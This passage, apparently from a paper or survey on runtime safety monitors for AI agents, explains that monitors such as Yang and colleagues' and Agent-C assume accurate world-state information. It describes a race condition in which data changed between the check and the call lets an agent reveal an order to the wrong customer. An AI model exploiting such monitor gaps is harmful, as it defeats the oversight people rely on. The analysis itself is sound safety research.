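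The model of the environment can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues assume that their monitor always has correct information about which propositions are true and how each action will change them. They could read object positions and states directly from the simulator, but a robot in a real home has to rely on its sensors. Agent-C similarly relies on no other process changing the stored data. If another program transfers an order to a different customer between the check and the call, the agent can reveal the order to the wrong person even though the call passed the check.
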